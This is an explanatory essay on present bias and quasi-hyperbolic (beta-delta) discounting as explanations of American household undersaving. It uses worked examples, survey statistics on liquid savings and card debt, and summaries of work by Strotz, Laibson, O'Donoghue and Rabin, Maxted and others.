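# Present bias and quasi-hyperbolic discounting as explanations of household undersaving

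## Why households save, and the pattern that needs explaining

Present bias is the tendency to give extra weight to the present. A person with present bias may plan to save next month and then, when next month comes, prefer to spend. Economists use present bias to explain household undersaving, which means saving less than people would have chosen for themselves in advance. They usually model it with quasi-hyperbolic, or beta-delta, discounting, which adds one parameter to the standard model of saving.

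Much of the interest in present bias comes from a pattern in household finances that is best documented in the United States. Many households keep little cash and pay more than 20 percent interest on credit card debt while owning a house and a retirement account worth many times the debt. Designers also build discounting into many AI agents, which raises the related question of whether an agent that discounts heavily, or looks only a short way ahead, would accumulate too few resources.

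### The standard model of saving

Economists use a number, called utility, to represent how much a person benefits from a year's spending. Utility rises with spending, but each extra dollar adds less than the one before. Under logarithmic utility, a common choice, an extra dollar adds four times as much utility for someone who spends $20,000 a year as for someone who spends $80,000.

Utility that arrives later usually counts for less. The discount factor, δ, is the weight on a unit of utility one period later, relative to now: with a yearly δ of 0.95, 100 units next year weigh as much as 95 today. Under exponential discounting a person applies the same factor every year, so the weights run 1, 0.95, 0.9025 and so on. The household then chooses its spending in each year, c₀, c₁, c₂ and onwards, to maximise

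u(c₀) + δu(c₁) + δ²u(c₂) + …

within the limits of its income, its wealth and what it can borrow. Because the ratio between neighbouring years is always δ, the passage of time alone gives no reason to revise the plan. Suppose a 30-year-old compares 100 units of utility at age 40 with 104 units at age 41. She prefers the earlier 100, since 0.95 × 104 is only 98.8. At 40 she faces the same comparison and makes the same choice.

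One motive for saving is that extra spending is worth less the more a person already spends. Suppose a worker earns $60,000 a year for 40 years and then lives for 20 years with no income. For simplicity, suppose also that interest is zero and δ is 1. The worker does best by spreading the $2.4 million of lifetime earnings evenly, at $40,000 a year, which means saving $20,000 a year while working and retiring with $800,000. Economists call this consumption smoothing, and it is the core of the life-cycle model of saving.

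Interest and impatience tilt the plan. If the worker moves one dollar from this year to the next, she gives up u′(cₜ), the utility of the last dollar she spends this year. In return she gets 1 + r dollars next year, where r is the interest rate, and each of those is worth u′(cₜ₊₁) discounted by δ. At the best plan, and so long as she is free to move money in either direction, she cannot gain by shifting a dollar either way:

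u′(cₜ) = δ(1 + r)u′(cₜ₊₁)

When δ(1 + r) equals 1, spending stays level. When it is above 1, spending rises over time. The rate of increase depends on relative risk aversion, ρ, which measures how strongly a person dislikes uneven consumption (logarithmic utility has a ρ of 1).

Households also save as a buffer against bad luck. With interest still at zero and δ at 1, a household that earns $40,000 this year, knows it will earn the same next year, and looks no further ahead has no reason to save. If next year's income is instead equally likely to be $20,000 or $60,000, average income is the same, but under logarithmic utility the household saves about $4,500, because an extra dollar would be worth much more if income fell than if it rose.

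Major unexpected expenses are common. In the annual survey behind the Federal Reserve's *Economic Well-Being of U.S. Households in 2025* (2026), 59 percent of adults reported at least one in the previous twelve months. The most common were vehicle repairs, house repairs and medical bills, each with a median cost between $1,000 and $1,999.

### Liquid wealth, illiquid wealth and windfalls

Savings work as a buffer only if the household can get at them. Liquid wealth is money that a household can spend at once without penalty, less its credit card debt. A family with $3,000 in a checking account and $1,000 owing on a card has $2,000 of liquid wealth. Illiquid wealth is costly or slow to spend. A family with a $300,000 house and a $200,000 mortgage has $100,000 of it, but has to sell the house or borrow against it to pay for a new gearbox. *A Model of the Consumption Response to Fiscal Stimulus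 Payments* (Kaplan and Violante, 2014) builds its model around this division. Households in the model can hold a liquid asset with a low return, such as cash or a checking account, and an illiquid asset with a high return and a transaction cost, such as housing or a retirement account.

The split affects how people react to extra money. The marginal propensity to consume, or MPC, is the share of an extra dollar that a household spends within a stated period. Someone who receives $1,000 and spends $250 of it within three months has a quarterly MPC of 0.25. The smoothing worker described above, with 40 years left to live, would instead spread the $1,000 over all of them, spending $25 a year, or about $6 a quarter.

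Real households look more like the first case. Kaplan and Violante summarise a wide body of evidence that households spend about 25 percent of tax rebates and similar payments on nondurable goods in the quarter they receive them, roughly forty times the smoothing worker's figure. A household with no liquid wealth and little room to borrow may spend a windfall quickly because it has been putting off purchases until money came in.

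### What American households hold

A large minority of adults have little cash in reserve. The Federal Reserve reports that in October 2025, 63 percent of adults said they would pay an unexpected $400 expense entirely with cash, savings or a card they would pay off at the next statement. Twelve percent said they could not pay it by any means. The 63 percent figure understates how many people could pay without borrowing, since 70 percent said they could cover an expense of at least $500 from savings alone. Some people would apparently borrow even though they have the cash.

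Larger buffers are less common. Fifty-five percent of adults had set aside enough for three months of expenses, and 30 percent could not have covered three months even by borrowing or selling assets. Income explains much of this, since only 21 percent of adults with family incomes under $25,000 had a three-month fund, but not all of it, because a quarter of adults with family incomes of $100,000 or more also lacked one.

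The Federal Reserve's other main source, the Survey of Consumer Finances, measures balances in dollars every three years. In 2022, the median family had $8,000 in checking, savings and similar accounts (Puri, *Americans Have Just $8,000 in Median Bank Savings*, 2026). That is about five weeks' income at the 2025 survey's median of $82,200 (Money Talks News, *Americans’ Wealth and Income Are Up, but Credit Card Debt Is Too*, 2026).

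Card debt is widespread too. In the 2025 Survey of Consumer Finances, about 45 percent of families still owed money on a card after their last payment (FitzGerald, 2026, *Average Credit Card Debt Hit $8,000. The Median Is Just $3,100*). The mean balance, about $8,000, is far above the median of about $3,100 because a small group owes a great deal. Card interest rates were above 22 percent in August 2026 (PYMNTS, 2026, *Consumers Cut Extras as Credit Card Debt Nears a Record*), so a family that keeps the median balance for a year pays nearly $700 in interest.

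US credit card debt reached a record $1.29 trillion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Credit card debt hits record high as Americans struggle with cost-of-living* (Bragg, 2026). That total is a poor measure of how many people borrow, because it includes purchases that cardholders will pay off in full. Carrying a balance has become less common. The Federal Reserve found that 45 percent of cardholders did so at least once in the year to October 2025, down from 57 percent a decade earlier.

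Hardship explains much of the recent growth in this debt, so not all of it is a sign of weak self-control. When the Federal Reserve linked survey answers to credit records, it found that average card balances had risen over two years by $2,530 among people who were "finding it difficult to get by" and by $59 among those "living comfortably". But 36 percent of adults with family incomes of $100,000 or more had carried a balance during the year, and low income is not a plausible explanation for most of them.

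Households look much better off when retirement accounts and housing are counted. In the 2025 Survey of Consumer Finances, 54.9 percent of families had a retirement account, with a median balance of $106,000 among those families (Revell, 2026, *Americans' retirement savings grow as more families participate in plans*). Sixty-three percent of adults own a home, including 82 percent of those aged 55 to 64. The median homeowner had $201,000 of equity in 2022, according to HumbleDollar, a personal finance site. Median net worth was $215,900 in 2025. A typical American family therefore can't readily use most of its wealth for an emergency such as a car repair.

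### The wealthy hand-to-mouth

Separate medians cannot show whether the same households have both a small buffer and large illiquid holdings. In the annual survey, 67 percent of adults have a retirement account or a pension and 45 percent lack a three-month fund, so at least 12 percent must be in both groups. Researchers have to examine individual households' balance sheets to find the actual overlap.

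Kaplan, Violante and Weidner (2014), in *The Wealthy Hand-to-Mouth*, did this. They sorted households by two tests, one for each kind of wealth:

| | Little illiquid wealth | Substantial illiquid wealth |
|---|---|---|
| **Little liquid wealth** | Poor hand-to-mouth | Wealthy hand-to-mouth |
| **Substantial liquid wealth** | Not hand-to-mouth | Not hand-to-mouth |

The cut-off for "little" liquid wealth comes from the pay cycle. A household that spends each paycheck evenly and has nothing left at the end of each pay period still holds half a paycheck on average. Kaplan and colleagues therefore count a household as hand-to-mouth if its liquid wealth is positive but no more than half its income per pay period. They also count households in debt that are within that same amount of their credit limit. They class hand-to-mouth households with positive illiquid wealth as wealthy hand-to-mouth.

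By this rule, roughly a third of American households in surveys through 2010 lived hand-to-mouth. The wealthy kind outnumbered the poor kind by about two to one, so a measure based only on net worth would miss most of these households. *The Wealthy Hand-to-Mouth* also finds the wealthy kind in the seven other countries it covers, including Canada, Germany and Spain. Using a long-running survey that follows the same American families, the paper reports evidence that wealthy hand-to-mouth households have a high MPC out of temporary changes in income.

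Households in this group are not necessarily making a mistake. In the model that Kaplan and colleagues use, some households are best off with no liquid wealth, because the higher return on illiquid assets more than makes up for less steady consumption. High-interest card debt is harder to explain this way, and the smoothing condition gives a rough idea of why.

If a household keeps its spending constant from year to year, δ(1 + r) must equal 1, where r is the real interest rate it pays or earns on its last dollar. Inflation averaged 3.6 percent a year between the last two surveys, according to the Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026). A 22 percent card rate is therefore about 18 percent in real terms, which implies a δ of about 0.85. A person with that discount factor gives utility thirty years away less than 1 percent of the weight of utility today,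 and would put little into a pension. Someone who is content to save at a real return of 5 percent has a δ of about 0.95 and gives that future utility a weight of 23 percent.

One household cannot have both discount factors, but the calculation is crude. It leaves out tax relief, employer contributions, the risk of losing a job and the benefit of living in a house one owns, any of which could make illiquid saving attractive to a fairly impatient person. A proper test has to include these in a full model and find the discounting that best fits the whole balance sheet, as the estimates from sixteen balance-sheet statistics do.

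### Three meanings of undersaving

People who say that households save too little may mean different things. Economists who study present bias compare what a household saves with what it would save under its long-run preferences, which are its preferences without the extra weight on the present. Others compare saving with a stated intention, such as a plan to save 10 percent of pay starting in January. Financial planners tend to use an adequacy benchmark, such as enough wealth at 65 to replace a given share of earlier earnings.

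The three standards can disagree about one person. Suppose a worker saves 8 percent of her pay. Her long-run preferences would choose 12 percent, she told her employer she meant to save 10, and a planner's benchmark is 7. She undersaves by the first two standards but not by the third. A person who discounts the future heavily but consistently may reach 65 with almost no savings, far below any planner's benchmark, and still have followed her own preferences exactly. People may also save less than they intended for reasons unrelated to their preferences, such as a car breaking down.

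Undersaving here has the first meaning unless the text says otherwise. Economists still disagree about whether Americans save enough by the third meaning, partly because they disagree about how much income a retired household needs. Survey answers do not settle the question. Only 35 percent of non-retirees told the Federal Reserve in 2025 that their retirement saving was on track, but respondents decided for themselves what "on track" meant.

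The first meaning is hard to apply because no survey records long-run preferences. Researchers have to infer them from choices, using a model that separates the extra weight people place on the present from ordinary impatience.

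## The beta-delta model, and how present bias differs from impatience

The beta-delta model gives present bias and ordinary impatience a parameter each. Judged from period t, a person's total utility is

Uₜ = uₜ + β(δuₜ₊₁ + δ²uₜ₊₂ + δ³uₜ₊₃ + …)

so the weights on successive periods run 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on. The discount factor δ works as it does in the standard model. The new parameter, β, applies once to everything after the present, however distant. If β equals 1, the formula is exponential discounting. If β is below 1, the person has present bias.

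In a lecture, Laibson (2018) uses the case in which β is 0.5 and δ is 1. A unit of utility then counts half as much as a unit now, whether it arrives next year or in thirty years. Someone with these values is perfectly patient about trade-offs between future years and is impatient only when one of the options is available now.

### From Strotz to Laibson

Economists studied broken plans before they had this formula. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1956) asked whether someone who picks the best spending plan today will still follow it later, if she is free to reconsider and nothing unexpected has happened. He let the weight on a future date depend on its distance from the present, and proved that she will always confirm her original plan only if she discounts exponentially. Someone who discounts in any other way will generally want to change the plan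 later.

Strotz supposed that most people are born overvaluing satisfactions that come soon, and that upbringing teaches them to plan more consistently. He relied on anecdotal evidence, such as resolutions that always start next month and used-car deals with no payments for two months.

The beta-delta weights come from work on saving by whole societies. Phelps and Pollak (1968), in *On second-best national saving and game-equilibrium growth*, applied them to generations, with β measuring how much a generation cares about all later generations relative to itself. They called the case in which β is 1 "perfect altruism", according to *Perfect and Total Altruism* (2008). Arrow, who later revived their approach, assumes that each generation knows it ought to treat all generations equally but does not feel compelled to sacrifice itself completely to that duty. Saving becomes a game because no generation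 can dictate what the next one does with its inheritance.

David Laibson's 1997 paper *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* applied the same weights to a single person, whose selves at different dates take the place of the generations. Each self decides only what to spend in its own period and inherits whatever the earlier selves left. Two years later, O'Donoghue and Rabin's *Doing It Now or Later* introduced the term "present-biased preferences" for the underlying tendency.

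### How a choice reverses

*The Hyperbolic Consumption Model* (Angeletos, Laibson and colleagues, 2001) shows the reversal with two neighbouring periods, 10 and 11. Viewed from period 0, a unit of utility has weight βδ¹⁰ in period 10 and βδ¹¹ in period 11. The ratio of the later weight to the earlier one is δ, because β cancels. Once period 10 arrives, the weights are 1 and βδ, so the ratio falls to βδ.

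Their simulations use yearly periods with a β of 0.7 and a δ of 0.957. Suppose a 30-year-old with these values compares 100 units of utility at age 40 with 110 units at age 41. At 30, she multiplies the 110 by 0.957, gets about 105, and prefers to wait. At 40, she multiplies it by 0.67 (β times δ), gets about 74, and takes the 100. Someone with a β of 1 and a δ of 0.67 is very impatient but never changes her mind, so she would choose the 100 at both ages.

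Laibson called the weights "quasi-hyperbolic" because they resemble a hyperbola, the curve psychologists had fitted to the choices of animals and later people. Angeletos and colleagues plot an example of each kind of discounting. Their hyperbola gives utility x years away a weight of 1/(1 + 4x)^¼.

| Delay | Exponential (δ = 0.944) | Beta-delta (β = 0.7, δ = 0.957) | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|---|
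| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 year | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 years | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| 10 years | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| 30 years | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.30 |

The weights in the last two columns fall by a third in the first year. After that, the beta-delta weight falls by 4.3 percent every year, while the hyperbolic weight falls by 14 percent in the second year and then by less each year, reaching about 2 percent in the eleventh. A person with hyperbolic weights can therefore change her mind about a choice between two future dates while both are still some way off, whereas a person with beta-delta weights does so only when the earlier date becomes the present.

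An experimenter can distinguish beta-delta from hyperbolic discounting by adding the same delay to both options. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015) argue in *Present Bias* that nearly all of the bias is towards now. They point out that when people look like exponential discounters after such a delay is added, the result favours beta-delta over hyperbolic discounting. They also admit that researchers have seldom compared the two forms directly.

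In the beta-delta model, "now" lasts one period, so an estimate of β means little without the length of that period. O'Donoghue and Rabin give the example of monthly spending data that reflect thirty daily decisions, each with a small present bias. An economist who fits a model with monthly periods to these data will find very strong impatience and mispredict how these people choose between now and a month from now.

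### Naive and sophisticated people

A present-biased person's behavior also depends on how present-biased she expects to be in the future. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2000), in *Choice and Procrastination*, write β^E for the value of β that she expects her future selves to have. A naive person has a β^E of 1, meaning she believes she will have no present bias from the next period onwards. A sophisticated person has a β^E equal to her true β. A partly naive person has a β^E between her true β and 1. If her β is 0.5 and her β^E is 0.8, for example, she knows she will be present-biased but underestimates how much. For simplicity, O'Donoghue and Rabin assume that she is certain of her mistaken estimate and does not learn from experience.

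Strotz had already described how the two extremes behave. The naive person makes the plan she likes best, carries out its first step, and then makes a new plan. The sophisticated person can try to bind her later selves. If she can't bind them, she looks for the best plan among those she will actually follow, a strategy Strotz called consistent planning.

People show signs of both anticipating their present bias and underestimating it. Someone who pays to restrict her own later choices must expect to misbehave without the restriction, while someone who predicts hundreds of times that she will start a diet tomorrow underestimates her tendency to put it off. Economists have found it hard to measure β^E, a person's belief about her own future β, because they need choices that reveal what people predict about their own behaviour.

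### Dividing 300 units over three periods

Suppose a person has 300 units of wealth to spend over three periods. She earns no interest, has logarithmic utility and cannot commit her later selves to a spending plan. Her δ is 1 and her β is 0.5.

Her long-run preferences, which set β to 1, weight the three periods equally, so they favor spending 100 in each. In period 1, however, she weights the periods 1, 0.5 and 0.5. With logarithmic utility, she does best by dividing her wealth in proportion to these weights, so she spends 150 and plans to spend 75 in each later period. The last dollar she spends now adds 1/150 to her utility. In either later period it would add 1/75, which she halves to 1/150, so in period 1 she sees no gain from moving money between periods.

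In period 2 she has 150 left. That period is now the present, so her weights are 1 on period 2 and 0.5 on period 3. She spends 100 instead of the 75 she had planned, which leaves 50 for period 3. That is half of what she would have had under the long-run plan and two-thirds of what she intended in period 1.

The calculation so far describes a naive person, who believed the 75/75 plan. A sophisticated person knows that in period 2 she will spend two-thirds of whatever she has. If she passes on an amount w, she expects to spend 2w/3 in period 2 and w/3 in period 3. She therefore chooses w to maximise

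ln(300 − w) + 0.5 × ln(2w/3) + 0.5 × ln(w/3)

The naive person maximises the same expression with w/2 in place of both 2w/3 and w/3. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so each version reduces to ln(300 − w) + ln(w) plus a constant. The constant is lower for the sophisticated person, who knows that she will divide the money badly, but it does not depend on w and so does not affect how much she saves. Both people save 150 in period 1 and end up spending 150, 100 and 50 over the three periods. In period 1 they differ only in what they expect to spend in period 2. The naive person expects to spend 75 and the sophisticated person 100, while a partly naive person with a β^E of 0.8 expects to spend about 83.

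Pollak proved in 1968 that naive and sophisticated people save the same amount under logarithmic utility. Groneck, Ludwig and Zimper (2024), in *Who Saves More, the Naive or the Sophisticated Agent?*, extend his result to other levels of relative risk aversion, ρ. The sophisticated person saves more than the naive one when ρ is above 1, because she cares more about protecting her consumption in the lean period she expects, and less when ρ is below 1, because she gives more weight to her later self's misuse of the money.

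In the 300-unit example, the naive and sophisticated person spend similar amounts in period 1. With a ρ of 2, the naive person spends 124.3 and the sophisticated person 123.2. With a ρ of 0.5, the naive person spends 200 and the sophisticated person 206.9. Teaching people about their own present bias would therefore do little to increase their saving in this setting, and could even reduce it.

The result holds only if people spend a fixed share of their wealth. Groneck and colleagues show that it fails when income is risky or borrowing is limited, because the amount one self passes on then affects the share the next self spends. But when Angeletos and colleagues simulated households with risky incomes, credit cards and an illiquid asset, naive and sophisticated households made nearly identical choices.

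### The same low saving from plain impatience

A second person also has 300 units and logarithmic utility, but she discounts exponentially with a δ of 0.618. Her weights on the three periods are 1, 0.618 and 0.382. The two later weights add up to 1, as they did for the present-biased person, so she also spends 150 in period 1. She plans to spend 93 in period 2 and 57 in period 3. When period 2 arrives, she divides her remaining 150 in the ratio 1 to 0.618, which gives the same amounts she planned.

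| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Plan made in period 1 for periods 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present-biased person (β = 0.5, δ = 1) | 150 | 100 | 50 | 75 and 75 if naive |
| Impatient person (β = 1, δ = 0.618) | 150 | 93 | 57 | 93 and 57 |
| Long-run plan of the present-biased person | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 and 100 |

An economist would find it hard to distinguish the first two people from their bank balances alone, but only the present-biased person saves too little by her own long-run standard.

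The resemblance can become exact with a longer horizon. Laibson (1996), in *Hyperbolic Discount Functions, Undersaving, and Savings Policy*, considers consumers with a β of 0.6, a δ of 0.99 and a ρ of 3, who earn 4 percent interest. Their spending follows the same path as that of exponential consumers with a δ of 0.977, so data on that path cannot distinguish the two groups. Changes in interest rates would distinguish them, because the two groups respond differently.

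Present-biased people do not always save the least. Strotz noted that an inconsistent "spendthrift" may behave more conservatively than a consistent planner who discounts more heavily. With a δ of 0.3, a consistent planner would spend 216 of the 300 units in period 1 and have 19 left for period 3.

Low wealth is therefore weak evidence of present bias, and so is regret. By period 3 the impatient person might well wish she had saved more, even though she followed her plan exactly. Angeletos and colleagues cite a 1997 survey in which 76 percent of respondents believed they should be saving more for retirement, but they too are wary of evidence based on what people think they should do.

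A broken plan is better evidence, provided nothing else changed in the meantime. Economists can also compare choices over different horizons. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015) imagine a man who cares 1 percent more about utility today than tomorrow. If he discounted exponentially, his yearly discount factor would be 0.99³⁶⁵, or about 0.026, and he would care roughly forty times as much about today as about the same day next year. Hardly anyone is that impatient, so even a slight preference for today over tomorrow points to present bias. A daily preference of 0.1 percent implies a more believable yearly factor of 0.69, but exponential discounting would apply the same factor to every later year, including between seven and eight years from now.

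O'Donoghue and Rabin note that borrowing on a credit card to spend now depends heavily on β, while saving for retirement depends mostly on δ. In the rough calculation above, card debt implied a discount factor of about 0.85 and retirement saving one of about 0.95. A person with a β of 0.9 and a δ of 0.95 fits both, because her discount factor is 0.855 (βδ) between this year and next and 0.95 (δ) between later years. A serious estimate also has to allow for what she expects her future selves to do.

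### Why use long-run preferences as the standard?

Calling a present-biased person's choices undersaving favors one set of her preferences over another. O'Donoghue and Rabin justify this in *Doing It Now or Later* by imagining her preferences in a period 0, when she has no decision to make. From there, β applies equally to every period in which she will spend, so it doesn't affect how she ranks spending plans. In the 300-unit example, she would choose to spend 100 in each period.

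The main argument for this standard is that she uses it herself whenever a choice doesn't affect her present spending. In period 1 she wants equal spending in periods 2 and 3, and she changes her mind only when period 2 arrives. Strotz similarly trusted people to divide resources between two future dates as well as any government could, provided neither date was close. He worried about choices that bring immediate satisfaction but leave the person worse off later. Some economists go further and regard the extra weight on the present as an illusion that makes today's burdens and pleasures seem larger than they are.

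Critics reply that judging a person's welfare by her initial preferences favors the self who plans over the self who acts. *Commitment and Welfare* (Caliendo and Findley, 2014) collects several versions of this objection. Gul and Pesendorfer, who explain self-control problems by the disutility of resisting temptation instead of by conflict between selves, find it odd to protect the interests of "nonexistent former selves". Brocas, Carrillo and Dewatripont see no normative foundation for equating welfare with initial preferences. Strotz himself compared a person over time to a family of brothers who take turns controlling an estate, and doubted that the ethical question had an answer.

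One can also dispute that time inconsistency is a fault. Galperti and Strulovici (2013), in *The Logical Consistency of Time Inconsistency*, argue that someone who truly looks ahead cares about her overall well-being in future periods, not only her momentary utility in each. They conclude that such a person is necessarily time inconsistent. If they are right, a changed plan is not in itself a sign of error.

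We can avoid choosing between selves by looking for a plan that all of them prefer. In the 300-unit example, the person actually spends 150, 100 and 50. Suppose she could instead commit to 140, 100 and 60. By her period 1 weights she is better off, because the 10 units she gives up go to period 3, when she needs them most, and she can't overspend them in period 2. In period 2 she spends the same as before and has more to look forward to, and in period 3 she has 60 units instead of 50. All three selves even prefer 116, 100 and 84 to the actual path, and this remains true if the later selves care about past spending as much as present spending.

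Caliendo and Findley reach a similar conclusion for a whole lifetime of saving. In their simulations of people with hyperbolic discounting, every self preferred the plan made at the start of life to the path actually followed, whatever weight it gave to past spending. They measured each self's gain from the initial plan as a share of what it could gain by rewriting its whole life, past included, to suit itself. This share varied a good deal, falling as low as 6 percent for some selves when they ignored the past. When the selves discounted the past and the future in the same way, the smallest share was 23 percent.

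The plan made at the start of life differs from the β = 1 plan because the first self also favours its own present. Caliendo and Findley note that the two plans are almost indistinguishable with many periods and ordinary values of β. With three periods they are far apart, since the first self's plan is 150, 75, 75 and the β = 1 plan is 100, 100, 100.

In the three-period case, all the selves would accept some extra saving in period 1, but not as much as the long-run plan of spending 100 in each period requires. By her period-1 weights, the person prefers her actual path to that plan, because the plan would make her give up too much now. O'Donoghue and Rabin consider it too strict to require unanimity, since a single self could then veto a plan that nearly all the others much prefer. On their view, she undersaves by 50 units in period 1. An economist who insists on unanimity can still say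 that she undersaves, but only by about 35 units.

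## How present bias lowers liquid wealth

Present bias weakens the motive to hold a buffer. The household that earns $40,000 this year and expects either $20,000 or $60,000 next year saves about $4,500 if it does not discount at all. It would save about $2,800 with a β of 0.9 and nothing with a β of 0.75. With a β below 0.75, it would want to borrow.

That household looks only one year ahead and will spend everything it has next year, so β reduces the value of every dollar it saves. Over a longer horizon, the value of a saved dollar depends on what later selves do with it.

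### What a saved dollar is worth

Harris and Laibson (2001), in *Dynamic Choices of Hyperbolic Consumers*, extended the standard model's smoothing condition to a sophisticated person who faces uncertain income and a borrowing limit. If she saves one more dollar in period t, it grows to 1 + r dollars in period t+1. Her next self then spends a share m of each extra dollar (her marginal propensity to consume, or MPC) and saves the rest.

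Each dollar that the next self spends adds u′(cₜ₊₁) to utility in period t+1. Today's self weights that utility by βδ, as she does any utility one period away.

Today's self values a dollar more if the next self saves it than if she spends it. At her best plan, the next self is indifferent between spending and saving her last dollar, so she values a saved dollar at u′(cₜ₊₁). That value includes her discount of β on all utility from period t+2 onwards. Today's self does not apply β between periods t+1 and t+2 and so values the saved dollar at u′(cₜ₊₁)/β, relative to utility in period t+1. Discounting this back to today by βδ cancels the β and leaves a weight of δ on u′(cₜ₊₁).

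Putting the two parts together gives the condition for the best choice in period t, so long as she is not at her borrowing limit:

u′(cₜ) = (1 + r) × E[(m·βδ + (1 − m)·δ) × u′(cₜ₊₁)]

Here E is the average over her possible incomes. Economists call this kind of condition an Euler equation. The term m·βδ + (1 − m)·δ is her effective discount factor, an average of βδ and δ weighted by the next self's MPC. If β is 1, this factor equals δ and the equation becomes the standard smoothing condition.

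This relationship holds in the 300-unit example, where β is 0.5 and δ is 1. The person spends two-thirds of her remaining wealth in period 2, so her effective discount factor in period 1 is 2/3 × 0.5 + 1/3 × 1, or 2/3. Her last unit of spending in period 1 adds 1/150 to utility, which is two-thirds of the 1/100 that her last unit adds in period 2. In period 3 she has nothing left to save for, so her MPC is 1 and her effective discount factor in period 2 is 0.5. The 1/100 that her last unit adds in period 2 is half of the 1/50 that her last unit adds in period 3.

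The intuition, as Lau (2001) explains in *On the Euler Equations of Hyperbolic-Discounting Growth Models*, is that today's self expects later selves to overspend, so she would rather they saved an extra dollar than spent it. The weighted average also holds in models in which a whole economy accumulates capital if the MPC is measured out of everything available to spend in the period, as it is in Harris and Laibson. Lau warns that it does not carry over to these models because Lau measures the MPC out of capital before that capital has earned its return.

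### Why people with little cash act most impatiently

The marginal propensity to consume (MPC) usually falls as liquid wealth rises. With a β of 0.5 and a δ of 0.99, an MPC of 0.8 gives an effective discount factor of about 0.59, and an MPC of 0.05 gives one of about 0.97. The same person can therefore act very impatiently when she is short of cash and almost like a patient exponential discounter when she is not. When she has little cash, she sees little point in saving because her next self will spend most of what she puts aside. An emergency that empties her account also makes her act less patiently, so she rebuilds her buffer more slowly. In an example from Harris and Laibson, the implied discount rate ranges from 5 to 41 percent as the MPC changes.

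This helps explain the card debt puzzle. Card debt implied a discount factor of about 0.85. A household with a β of 0.5 and a δ of 0.99 has that effective discount factor when its yearly marginal propensity to consume is about 0.28.

At the other extreme, Laibson (2018), in *Intertemporal Choice Theory*, considers people with logarithmic utility who keep their spending constant by living off the return on their wealth. With a δ of 0.99, exponential discounters would do this at an interest rate of about 1 percent, and people with a β of two-thirds would do it at about 1.5 percent. Present bias has little effect on the return they need because they spend only 1.5 cents a year out of an extra dollar.

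Economists often explain differences in wealth by assuming that some people are more patient than others. Maxted (2025), in *Present Bias Unconstrained*, points out that under present bias, wealth also affects patience. A present-biased person who builds up savings should begin to act more patiently, whereas if people differ only in how patient they are, saving more should not change how a person discounts the future.

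### How much more a present-biased person spends

The Euler equation links spending in neighbouring periods but does not give its level. Maxted derives the level by comparing a present-biased person with an exponential one who has the same wealth, income, long-run discounting and relative risk aversion. At every level of wealth, the present-biased person's spending equals the exponential person's multiplied by

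(β^E/β)^(1/ρ) × ρ/(ρ − (1 − β^E))

For a fully naive person, β^E is 1 and the second factor drops out. She expects to behave like the exponential person from the next moment on, so she puts the same value on having an extra dollar later as that person does, but multiplies it by β. She spends until the utility of her last dollar is β times the exponential person's. Since u′(c) is c^(−ρ), her spending is β^(−1/ρ) times as high. With a β of 0.5 and a ρ of 2, she spends 1.41 times as much.

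For a sophisticated person, β^E equals β and the first factor drops out, so with the same β and ρ she spends 1.33 times as much as the exponential person. She spends less than the naive person, as in the 300-unit example with the same ρ. With a ρ of 1, the naive and sophisticated people both spend twice as much as the exponential person. Their equal spending is Pollak's result for logarithmic utility. It holds here even when income is risky, but it does not in the discrete-time analysis by Groneck and colleagues.

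When ρ is 2, a naive person with a β of 0.56 would spend just as much as a sophisticated one with a β of 0.5. Maxted concludes that data on spending and saving will rarely reveal whether people foresee their own present bias.

These multiples apply at a given level of wealth, but the extra spending reduces wealth over time. Suppose someone has $1 million earning 4 percent, no other income and a long-run discount rate of 4 percent, and expects to live off the money indefinitely. An exponential discounter would spend $40,000 a year and keep the $1 million. A naive person with a β of 0.5 and a ρ of 2 would initially spend about $56,600 a year, so her wealth would shrink by about 1.7 percent a year. After 21 years she would be spending less than the exponential discounter, and after 30 years she would have about $610,000 left.

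The two main assumptions behind Maxted's formula are that relative risk aversion is the same at every level of spending and that the person never reaches a borrowing limit. Maxted defends the second by arguing that people can nearly always borrow from someone, such as a payday lender, pawnbroker or loan shark, if they accept a high enough interest rate. The model also treats the present as a single instant, so each self controls spending only for a moment.

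If borrowing limits do bind, economists can no longer calculate a present-biased person's spending by scaling up an exponential discounter's. A person at her limit can spend only her current income, less any interest she owes, so her β doesn't affect her spending. A sophisticated person also knows that the limit will stop her later selves from overspending, which changes how much she saves before she reaches it. Economists can still solve the model on a computer.

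Maxted also considers a person who has constant income, only a liquid account, and a return on savings too low to keep her from spending them down. If she is present-biased, she always borrows something after her savings run out, whatever the initial interest rate on debt. A high borrowing rate can keep an exponential discounter in the same position at exactly zero.

This is because interest accumulates slowly, while present bias applies its full discount to even a short delay. A rate of 25 percent a year is about 0.06 percent a day, far less than the 20 percent by which someone with a β of 0.8 discounts tomorrow. The result concerns only whether she borrows, and she may not borrow much. Maxted uses the same framework to question whether present bias increases the demand for illiquid assets.

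### A simulation that holds total wealth fixed

Angeletos and colleagues tested whether present bias could explain the form in which households hold wealth. They simulated households headed by high school graduates, who start work at 20, retire at 63 and live to 90 at most. These households have risky incomes and earn 3.75 percent on liquid savings, after tax and inflation. They can borrow up to 30 percent of the average income at their age on a credit card, at a real rate of 11.75 percent. The card rate is two percentage points below the average at the time, to allow for borrowers who default.

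The households can also buy an illiquid asset that resembles a house. It provides services worth 5 percent of its value each year, but selling it costs $10,000 plus 10 percent of its value. Their relative risk aversion is 2.

The simulation compares exponential discounters (δ = 0.944) with sophisticated present-biased people (β = 0.7, δ = 0.957). Angeletos and colleagues chose each δ so that median wealth at ages 50 to 59 was 3.2 times income, as in the Survey of Consumer Finances. This makes the two populations save about the same amount in total, so the simulation shows how present bias changes what households hold but cannot show that it lowers total wealth.

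| | Exponential | Present-biased | Survey data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households with liquid assets above one month's income | 73% | 40% | 43% |
| Liquid assets as a share of all assets | 51% | 41% | 10% |
| Households borrowing on a card | 19% | 51% | 70% of those with a card |
| Average card debt | $900 | $3,400 | Over $5,000 per household with a card |
| Spending response to a predictable extra dollar of income | $0.03 | $0.17 | $0.19 to $0.33 |
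| Unexplained fall in spending around retirement | 3% | 14.5% | 11.6% |

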